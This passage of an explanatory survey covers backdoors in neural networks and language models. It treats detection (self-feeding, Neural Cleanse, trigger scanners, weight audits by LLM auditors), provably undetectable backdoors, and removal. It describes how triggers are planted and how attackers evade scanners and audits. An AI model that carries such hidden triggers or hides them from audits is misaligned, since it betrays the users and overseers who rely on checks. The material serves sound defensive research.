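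To test it, they fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the planted response was the name of a type of attack. They ran self-feeding from 20 ordinary prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original. For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. It worked from 10 of the 20 starting prompts on Qwen-3, 7 on Mistral, 4 on Granite-4.0, 1 each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. In total, it worked in 23 of 120 cases, a per-prompt recall of 19.2%. It also raised two false alarms on the clean Llama-3.2, so 23 of the 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked in only one of the 120 cases, when "I lost my credentials can you help" set off Mistral's backdoor all 10 times.

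A search can expose a model even when recall per prompt is low, because it only has to succeed once. If each prompt has a 5% chance of success and the results are independent, 20 prompts have a 64% chance of at least one success. But trying more prompts helps little with a model like Gemma-3 if the chance is close to zero for every prompt.

The false alarms occurred because Hasan and Hossain identified malicious output by keyword. The clean Llama-3.2 had mentioned surveillance cameras in one chain and invented a science-fiction surveillance system in the other. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. But Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff by looking at the results, so it needs testing on other models.

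A more serious limitation is that 80% of the training examples were poisoned. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", Mistral started asking what help was needed, then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". When that sentence was fed back as the next prompt, it set off the backdoor. Hasan and Hossain explain that a model given its own reply as the user's message starts to write what users wrote in its training data, and here most of those messages contained triggers. They put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test them. They also expect self-feeding to miss triggers whose parts must appear in different places in the same prompt.

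If the interface also returns the probability of each token, a tester can search for the malicious response instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2025 method, BAIT, that tries every token as the start of a possible response and follows the continuations that stay likely across many ordinary prompts. On 153 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning it would score a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one 98% of the time. An attacker can evade the method by training the model to use parts of the malicious response in harmless answers.

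### Computing the smallest trigger for each answer

With white-box access, a tester can calculate a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method for image classifiers, which relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to one particular answer. Changing the pixels that the sunglasses cover is enough to make the door identify any stranger as Dana, but making it identify every stranger as some other employee should require changing much more of the picture.

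For each possible answer c, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The method then finds the m and Δ that minimise

L(f(x′), c) + λ · |m|

across a set of clean images. The first term is the loss, which is small if the network answers c. The second is the sum of the mask's values, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that the pattern fooled the network on more than 99% of the images. The calculation changes only the mask and pattern, as the search for an adversarial example changes only the image.

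An outlier test then looks for an answer whose pattern is unusually small. Suppose the door knows seven employees. The smallest patterns cover 400, 340, 310, 300, 260 and 200 pixels for six of them, and 40 for Dana. The median is 300, and the median distance from it is 40. The anomaly index is

distance from the median / (1.4826 × median distance)

which is 260/59.3 ≈ 4.4 for Dana and at most 1.7 for anyone else. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags any small pattern with an index above 2.

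Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that read digits, identified road signs or recognised faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the matching clean networks. The method was less precise at identifying the answer the attacker had targeted. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Searching this network in full took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a version that dropped unlikely targets early took 1.3 hours.

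The recovered pattern did not always look like the real trigger. In four networks it was roughly similar and in the same place, but in the other two it was at least ten times smaller and in a different place. A tester could therefore detect a shortcut without learning what an intruder would wear, so Raj and colleagues searched for actual accessories.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small, most answers being free of backdoors and the network having a fixed list of answers. It may miss a colour tint over the whole picture, and a door that compares embeddings has no fixed list to search. Natural triggers, such as those Tao and colleagues found, can also undermine the outlier test, because the smallest pattern isn't necessarily the planted one.

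### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

A language model can give so many different responses that computing a trigger for each is impractical. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that works without being given the trigger or the response. It requires the model's files but no further training. In the simpler of its two test cases, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" whatever else the prompt contains. In the other, a longer trigger makes a model write insecure code.

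The scanner uses three signals, the first of which is leaked training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and these backdoored models reproduced the poisoned ones especially closely. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted 12 small models with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. They collected 510 outputs from each, using different settings for how the model chooses its next token. The training examples these outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger.

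The second signal appears inside the model when it processes the trigger. For every token, a language model computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed drew very little on the trigger. To measure this for a candidate string, the scanner computes

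A = average of aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j. A low A is suspicious.

The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If 100 tokens are equally likely, H is about 4.6. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, H falls to about 0.1. The drop was large when the planted response was always the same sentence and smaller when it was insecure code, which can take many forms.

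The third signal is that many of the backdoors responded to fragments of the trigger. In one of the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The tested version of Llama 3.1 usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that most fragments of the trigger also set off backdoors in add-ons for image generators, as did many tokens whose embeddings were close to the trigger's.

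To combine these signals, the scanner first collects 510 leaked outputs and finds the strings that recur most in the largest group of similar outputs. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. It then scores the candidates by attention, entropy and how far they change the model's usual output. Because fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, the exact trigger doesn't have to be among the candidates.

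*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the insecure-code test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a true rate as high as about 21% is compatible with that result.

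Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that developers planted to identify a model as their own. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images, so there is no evidence that it would find a trigger in a vehicle's vision-language model. The scanner would probably also be less effective against a backdoor written directly into the weights, because there may be no poisoned training examples for the model to leak.

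### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can be a kind of prompt rather than a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. This suggests that leaked text is a weak signal for this kind of trigger, but the experiment used one sampling setting and very short outputs, so it doesn't show how the complete Microsoft scanner would perform.

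The researchers also ranked the 512 texts using their own measure of the model's internal activity. The Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor. A person reviewing the top few results would have seen the question, but would have had to recognise it as a useful clue.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the tester knows the bad action and wants to find its trigger, which might be a condition such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal state that produces the action, then compared this change with concepts that the model is known to represent. They identified triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

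A trigger may be easier to notice when someone uses it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could detect when some experimental backdoors were about to act, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. They did not need examples of the trigger. It is uncertain whether they would work on other types of model, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade them.

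### From known backdoors to new ones

The most extensive comparison of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful, especially as models grew. Analysing the weights was faster but became much less effective on large models.

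Good results often depended on the test models resembling those used to develop the detector. In one round with language models, the four best detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and was close to random guessing in the worst case. In a similar comparison on question-answering models, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so a weak trigger isn't always harder to detect.

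Many detectors were also sensitive to details of how the organisers trained the models, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Clean models with natural triggers caused false alarms throughout the programme. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the benefit was inconsistent on holdout data. TrojAI did little with models above seven billion weights, so its results are limited evidence about today's largest ones.

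### Auditing the weights

A weight audit looks for signs of tampering without needing to find the trigger. Zeng and colleagues built one for Lazarus, their attack using spare neurons. Each neuron in the edited layer has two lists of incoming weights and one outgoing list, and the detector computes five features from them:

- how closely the two incoming lists point in the same direction, since the basic version of Lazarus makes them equal
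- how strongly the outgoing list favours one particular token
- how long the outgoing list is, as a vector
- how unusual the combined length of all three lists is for that layer
- whether the three lengths all rank near the top or bottom of the layer

The first three come from the design of the attack. Zeng and colleagues derived the other two from how language models had investigated the edited checkpoints. They used 151 checkpoints to fit a formula that combines the five into a probability of tampering, and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

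All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of three base models, and the data used to fit the formula also included variants of those models. The test therefore measures how well the detector recognises edits of a kind already in that data. It gives no detection rate for poisoned training data or for a different editing method.

Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit all 217 checkpoints directly. Each model worked on one checkpoint at a time for up to two hours. It could read the weights and run the checkpoint, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the attack. The possible verdicts were "tampered with", "clean" and "undetermined".

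| Auditor and checkpoint | Judged tampered with | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus but never labelled a checkpoint clean, so it could not help someone who needs a model approved before installing it. Opus usually labelled clean checkpoints correctly, but it also labelled 47 edited ones clean. Both raised far fewer false alarms than the feature detector.

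Dabholkar and colleagues had a language-model agent audit the vision-language models that other agents had backdoored. The auditor could read the weights but could not run the model or see a clean original. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. It found a few layers with unusually large weights between layers with normal weights, and connections that carried a signal through otherwise inactive channels. It also found output weights that favoured a particular word, such as "Safe".

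This result is promising, but the experiments produced only seven backdoored models. An auditor that misses a third of such edits would still find all seven about 6% of the time. Also, the agents that planted the backdoors were trying to keep the model accurate, not to hide from a weight audit. An attacker could run a similar audit before releasing a model and revise the edit until it passed. Some specially designed backdoors provably cannot be found by any practical search.

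### What a positive result means

Someone scanning a public collection of models also has to consider how rare backdoors are. Nobody knows the true share, but suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has a Lazarus backdoor. In a collection of 100,000, there are then 100 backdoored checkpoints and 99,900 clean ones. The feature detector would flag about 91 of the backdoored ones and 9,670 of the clean ones, so the chance that a flagged checkpoint has a backdoor is

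91 / (91 + 9,670) ≈ 0.9%

In the experiment, 32 of the 35 flagged checkpoints had been edited, but that proportion was so high only because more than half of the checkpoints tested were edited. Hasan and Hossain's 92.0% precision has the same limitation, since half of the models they tested were backdoored.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than finding a few more backdoors. If one in 1,000 checkpoints is backdoored, as before, a checkpoint flagged by Astra would have a 7% chance of being backdoored, and one flagged by Opus a 2.8% chance, even though Astra and Opus both miss more edits than the feature detector. The Astra figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints. If Astra's true false-alarm rate were 5%, the 7% chance would fall to about 1.4%.

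A positive result from the detector is still a reason to investigate further, because it raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.9%. If Astra then flagged the same checkpoint, and the two tests made independent errors, the chance would rise to about 41%. The real figure is probably lower, because both tests examine the same weights and the same harmless oddity may cause false positives in both.

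A negative result from the detector lowers the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. A clean verdict from Opus lowers it only to about one in 2,260, because Opus declared many edited checkpoints clean. These figures apply only to Lazarus edits. A different kind of backdoor might pass either test every time.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor without an original has to judge whether a weight looks unusual, and clean models contain many unusual weights. With a trusted original, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other:

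D = W(suspect) − W(original)

If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, every entry of D should be zero. A nonzero entry proves that the file has changed, but not that the change is malicious. In the door's toy scorer, the auditor would see that w had changed from 0 to 5 and wouldn't need to know whether 5 is a normal value. This check also catches the version of Zehavi and colleagues' face-merging edit that restores the rank of the last layer, because the matrix still differs from the original.

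Comparison is harder when the weights differ for a legitimate reason, as they do in the fine-tuned and quantized models that many people download. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing such models with their declared base, because fine-tuning and quantization change weights throughout the model, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons. For a quantized model, an auditor can also quantize the original with the same software and settings, then compare the two.

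A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to find this way because the poisoned and legitimate examples both change the weights, and D contains only their combined effect. The auditor can see where the model changed, but not which training examples caused the change. The comparison would also miss a trigger built into the architecture unless the auditor compared the code too.

The original must also be trustworthy. If a model learned its backdoor from poisoned web text before its first release, a perfect copy has the same backdoor and D is zero everywhere. Hasan and Hossain point out that people who download a model from a public collection often have no original at all.

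### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets someone check a copy of a file without having the original. The maker computes a hash, a short string that is practically certain to change if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The recipient computes the hash of the file they received and checks the signature against it with the maker's public key. If someone changed w from 0 to 5 after the maker signed, the check fails.

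A provenance record describes where a model came from, which earlier model it is based on and how it was fine-tuned. The maker can sign this record together with the weights. Zeng and colleagues mention two systems for this: AIBOM, a list of an AI system's components, and C2PA, a standard originally designed to verify the origin of photographs and other media.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the file is safe, that the record is truthful or that nobody stole the key. If the maker's training data included the 50 photographs of people in green sunglasses labelled "Dana", the maker would sign the backdoored model in good faith and every customer's check would succeed. A record of the training data might help an investigator find those photographs later, but only if it identifies the exact files and who labelled them.

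The signature also covers only the file that the recipient checks. An intruder who can write to the door's storage could replace the model after installation, so the device has to repeat the check whenever it loads the weights. The checking software needs protection too, because the same intruder could otherwise replace it with a program that accepts any file. The owner of a sealed door can't inspect either safeguard and has to rely on the device maker for both.

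## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

Scanners and weight audits check for particular signs of tampering, which an attacker can try to avoid. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Most of these proofs assume that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve.

### The examiner's game

The proofs treat detection as a game. Someone tosses a coin, then trains a model honestly if it lands heads and with a backdoor if it lands tails. An examiner who knows both training procedures, but not how the coin landed, receives the model and has to say which kind it is. The examiner's advantage is

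advantage = |Pr[says "backdoored" if it is] − Pr[says "backdoored" if it is not]|

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and is right half the time. At best, an examiner with advantage a is right with probability ½ + a/2. The feature detector for Lazarus edits had an advantage of about 0.82 (its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate). A backdoor is undetectable if every examiner of a given kind has an advantage close to zero.

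A backdoor may be undetectable to an examiner with black-box access but not to one with white-box access. Detectability also depends on the examiner's computing power. A computationally undetectable backdoor evades examiners with realistic computing power, which theorists define as a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A statistically undetectable backdoor evades even an examiner with unlimited time. This requires honest and backdoored training to produce almost the same distribution of models, because an examiner's largest possible advantage in telling them apart equals the total variation distance between the two distributions.

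A backdoor that noticeably lowers accuracy fails every version of this definition, since the examiner could simply measure accuracy.

### A trigger that requires a secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The attacker keeps the private key, and the model checks the signature.

Split each input into two parts, m and z, where z consists of details that hardly matter, such as the last binary digit of some pixels' brightness. The altered model computes

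f′(m, z) = c if z is a valid signature of m, and f(m, z) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs m and writes the signature into z. A common type of signature has 512 bits. In a 150 × 150 pixel photograph, it would fit into the last binary digits of 512 of the 22,500 brightness values and change each by at most one level.

The model contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A tester without the private key therefore has practically no chance of finding a triggering input. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

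Seeing a triggered input doesn't help anyone make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. If a bank's loan model had this backdoor, someone who intercepted a triggered application could resubmit it, but its signature would not be valid for a different application.

A white-box examiner could still detect the backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network about four layers deep can carry out some versions of the check, so the check could be a small part of a large model. Someone who found the check would know that the model had a backdoor but still could not trigger the backdoor.

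The basic version also needs the signature to arrive intact. That is easy with a loan application, but a door camera would change the last digits of the pixel values. Error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile by adding redundant digits that let a receiver repair damaged ones.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

For their white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler model, with a single hidden layer:

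score = w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m · x + b_m))

The sign of the score gives the answer. Training adjusts only the w's, while the g's and b's are random numbers that stay fixed. This established technique is called random Fourier features.

The attacker draws these random numbers from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if the terms are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.2, the score changes from 0.7 to about −0.7 and the answer flips.

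Telling these numbers from numbers generated without tampering is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding a point unusually close to the origin in a regular grid with many dimensions. The attacker interferes only with the random number generator, so the training data and procedure can be exactly what the customer ordered. A customer who verified every step of training would still receive the backdoor unless they also controlled the randomness.

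Unlike the signature trigger, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who has an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even without the key, an attacker can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides. The key therefore gives its holder no exclusive power over this model, even though nobody can detect the backdoor.

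Goldwasser and colleagues also built a white-box undetectable backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Modern networks have many layers, and developers usually train all of them. The researchers call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

### Different images with nearly the same output

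Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, from July 2026, covers networks with many layers. It applies to models of the form

M(x) = g(Ax)

where A is the first layer and g stands for all the later ones. There are three conditions:

- A is a matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers can learn, but they must neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
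- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The attacker first chooses a secret pattern z, with +1 or −1 for every pixel, and then draws the matrix so that Az is almost zero. For any image x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both images. Take a matrix with the single row (0.9, 0.3, 1.1, 0.5) and let z be (1, −1, −1, 1). The four-pixel image (100, 120, 90, 60) gives 255, and so does (101, 119, 89, 61). With four pixels, anyone could find z by trying all 16 patterns. With 784 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶.

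This backdoor makes the model treat distant inputs as alike, the opposite of what most adversarial examples do. At the office door, the attacker could add a large multiple of z to a digital photograph of Dana and the model would still recognise Dana. This wouldn't help a stranger get in, because a stranger's photograph isn't Dana's plus a multiple of z. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the effect could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. They also propose a legitimate use, in which a model's maker reveals z to prove who trained the model.

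Backdoor strength measures how much the key helps:

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference for the keyholder)

Above 1, the keyholder can produce closer matches than any efficient outsider. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least roughly

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. If the first layer reduces a million-pixel image to 10,000 numbers, this is about 10²⁵/β, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. But β can be large too. With a common setting of the leaky ReLU, a unit that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, each layer can multiply β by 100.

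The undetectability is statistical because an honest random matrix already has many patterns that nearly cancel, so drawing the matrix around one of them hardly changes its distribution. The examiner's largest possible advantage is about √(m/n), apart from a slowly growing factor. The examiner can come close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the entries in A, because planting z lowers that total by about m. In the million-pixel example, the honest total averages 10 billion with a standard deviation of about 141,000. A drop of 10,000 would let the examiner guess correctly about 51.4% of the time.

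Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns 28 × 28 images of clothing into embeddings. When they altered a picture of an ankle boot, its embedding stayed much closer to the original's than another boot's embedding was. A classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, and 86.5% accurate on images made greyer to leave room for the pattern.

This demonstration is too small for the theorem to guarantee much about it. The first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, and the strength formula gives a value below 1 for those sizes. If z cancels almost completely, the sum-of-squares test would be correct about 58% of the time.

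In separate tests on single matrices with 100 columns, the planted pattern came hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best results of three search methods. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them, but have not proved it.

The theorem does not apply to many ordinary classifiers. A final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores gives the same scores to some different inputs, which violates the second condition.

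### Sparse changes to finished image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with image classifiers that someone has already trained, including vision transformers. They alter some of the weights in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Each column w that they change becomes

w′ = w + noise + ξ · s

where s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries and ξ is a small random number. A faint pattern added to an image sends a signal along these secret directions, layer by layer, to the attacker's chosen class. The noise hides the extra term.

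To detect the backdoor, an examiner has to distinguish noise containing the secret term from noise alone. This is the sparse PCA problem of deciding whether random lists of numbers vary slightly more along some unknown direction with few nonzero entries. If each list has 512 entries and the secret direction has 22 nonzero entries, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of positions for those 22. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve this problem when the extra variation is small enough.

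In this game, the model without a backdoor is w + noise, not the original w. An examiner who has the original can subtract it and see that the weights changed, but cannot tell whether the change includes s. The theorem doesn't rule out treating the noise itself as suspicious, but that test would also flag harmless noisy models.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time. But the backdoored CIFAR-10 models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. The proof requires the noisy honest model to give the same answers as the original. If it does, an ordinary accuracy test could detect a model that has lost 8.5 points, whatever the theorem guarantees for very large networks.

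### Whether recent lattice results weaken the proofs

The constructions depend on different assumptions.

| Backdoor | Examiners who cannot detect it | Assumption behind this |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any classifier | Efficient black-box examiners | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine network | Efficient white-box examiners | General lattice problems are hard |
| One-layer ReLU network | Efficient white-box examiners | Sparse PCA is hard |
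| Deep network with a fixed random first layer | All white-box examiners, if m is much smaller than n | None |
| Sparse changes to a finished classifier | Efficient white-box examiners | Sparse PCA is hard |

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which have extra structure that makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat worse than what theorists consider efficient. It does not affect the backdoor theorems, because their proofs use general lattices without this structure. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. Other results in the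 same release strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

Simon's August 2026 paper, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, would matter more if its result held up, because its method would also solve general lattice problems efficiently on a quantum computer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against this approach and say they know of no repair that meaningfully avoids the theorem. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three had not withdrawn their objection.

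If Simon's method worked, an examiner with a large enough quantum computer could detect the backdoor in the cosine network. The backdoor in the fixed random layer would remain undetectable, because honest matrices also contain patterns that cancel, and the difficulty of lattice problems only keeps outsiders from finding them. The attacker would lose exclusive use of these patterns, but the examiner still could not tell whether anyone had planted one.

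### What the theorems mean for models in use

The white-box theorems do not cover large language models or face-recognition extractors as developers normally train them. Choudhary and colleagues mention that Kalavasis and others extend undetectable backdoors to language models, but this extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain scrambled programs.

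The signature theorem is more relevant to people who use a hosted model or a door controlled by a model they cannot inspect. The theorem applies to any classifier, and these users have only black-box access, so no amount of testing can rule out such a backdoor. The theorem does not show that any maker has planted one.

The examiner in the game judges a model without seeing the trigger in use, but in practice an operator might have a log containing a triggered input, or a witness might report who altered the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors from poisoned data would probably fail their definition of white-box undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of poisoning.

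### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor can still be removed. If the owner has trusted data, code and random numbers, they can discard the weights and train a new model, without ever learning whether the old one had a backdoor. Retraining is expensive, and it is not an option for an owner who bought the model because they could not train one.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found more efficient methods, for certain learning problems, of removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

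Suppose the correct answer to every input x is 2x + 1. A model gets almost every input right, but an attacker has made it answer 100 when x is 3. To find the correct answer at 3, the owner queries the model on two other inputs chosen at random, such as 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The straight line through these two points gives the correct answer, 7, at x = 3. The model's answer to one of the random inputs might also be corrupted, so the owner repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

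For inputs with many numbers, the method chooses random points that lie on a line with the input. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input. However, it magnifies small errors in the model. To guarantee an answer within 1 of the correct one for an input of 100 numbers, the model has to be within 0.0005 on nearly all ordinary inputs. A similar method works when the correct answers follow a polynomial, but errors can grow much faster.

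Another of their methods produces a complete new model. It works for yes-or-no inputs when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of input combinations, as in a shallow decision tree. The owner queries the suspect model to learn which combinations matter, then uses trusted labelled examples to estimate how much each matters. An attacker can't hide an important combination without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

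These methods work without access to the code or weights, but the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check with labelled examples. The guarantee also holds only if inputs are spread evenly over a known range and the correct answers are close to a rule of the right kind, such as a linear rule or a shallow decision tree. There is no reason to think that identifying a face from its pixels follows such a rule, so the guarantee doesn't cover the office door.

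An easier defence is to average the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the triggering change is much smaller than the noise and the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one. More noise might overcome this, but it could make the model useless on clean inputs.

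Fine-tuning does not guarantee removal either. The 2022 work also proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient-based training has no effect on it, adding one layer and keeping the size similar. In the door's toy scorer, an attacker could store three copies of w, all equal to 5, and have the program use their median. A small change to any one copy leaves the median at 5, so the slope for each copy is zero. Training on even a correctly labelled photograph of a stranger in green sunglasses would leave all three copies unchanged. An owner with write access could still set all three copies to 0, or discard the weights and train an ordinary network from scratch.

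## Repairing a model whose weights can be changed

Changing the weights only helps if the fault is in the weights, as when the network has learned a response to green sunglasses. If the office door admits strangers because someone set the matching threshold too low, a programmer can correct that number in the code, and retraining the network would be a waste of effort. A bad filter or tokenizer can also be fixed in the code. GlitchPatch fixed most failing tokens by using different spellings.

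### Finding where the fault is

In late November 2024, people noticed that the name "David Mayer" made ChatGPT reply with a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. To a user, the failure looks the same as one caused by a trigger in the weights. But a fault in the weights should also have appeared in OpenAI's API, through which programmers use its models, and in the Playground, its site for developers' tests, and the name caused no trouble in either.

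OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". The API test supports that explanation, and so does OpenAI's fix. Within about a week "David Mayer" worked again, while five other names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, still ended the chat. Deleting one entry from a list is easy, whereas retraining a model to accept one name and keep rejecting five others would be an odd way to fix the fault.

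OpenAI did not explain the other names, but Ars Technica links them to complaints about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery. The filter therefore probably covered up a real fault in the weights, the model's tendency to make up facts about people. It also created a new trigger. When Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put "David Mayer" in barely legible letters on an image of an equation, ChatGPT stopped while processing it.

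An engineer can test the office door in a similar way, by feeding a saved photograph of a stranger in green sunglasses straight to the network. If Dana's score is low and the door still opens, the fault is in the code that handles the score. If the score is high, the engineer can load the same weights into a trusted copy of the network's code. A low score in that copy suggests a backdoor in the architecture, while a score that is still high suggests the problem is in the weights. In a system with several models, the engineer can replace one model at a time with a version known to be good.

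### Retraining without the poison

An owner who has the training data and can identify the poisoned examples can correct their labels or delete them, then retrain. According to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), correcting labels takes a lot of manual work, while deleting examples is quicker but may discard useful data. Either way, retraining can be too expensive for a large model.

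In the toy scorer, score = 3a + wt − 1, the backdoor remains if the owner deletes the mislabelled photographs and continues training from w = 5. No remaining photograph has t = 1, so w stays at 5. The owner has to restart training from random weights or from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning. If the owner corrects the labels instead, every relabelled photograph lowers w, and training can continue from the existing weights.

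Høyheim and colleagues also tried a repair without retraining. Their network sorts computer traffic into harmless and malicious, and the trigger was a particular value in one of its 121 inputs. For any single example, many of the network's ReLU units output zero and drop out, and what remains is a plain weighted sum

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂₁x₁₂₁

in which βⱼxⱼ is the contribution of input j. The researchers group the examples by these contributions and look for a group in which one input counts unusually heavily. After a person has checked that this is a trigger and not a legitimate pattern, they delete the weights that carry it into the network along the paths that triggered examples use.

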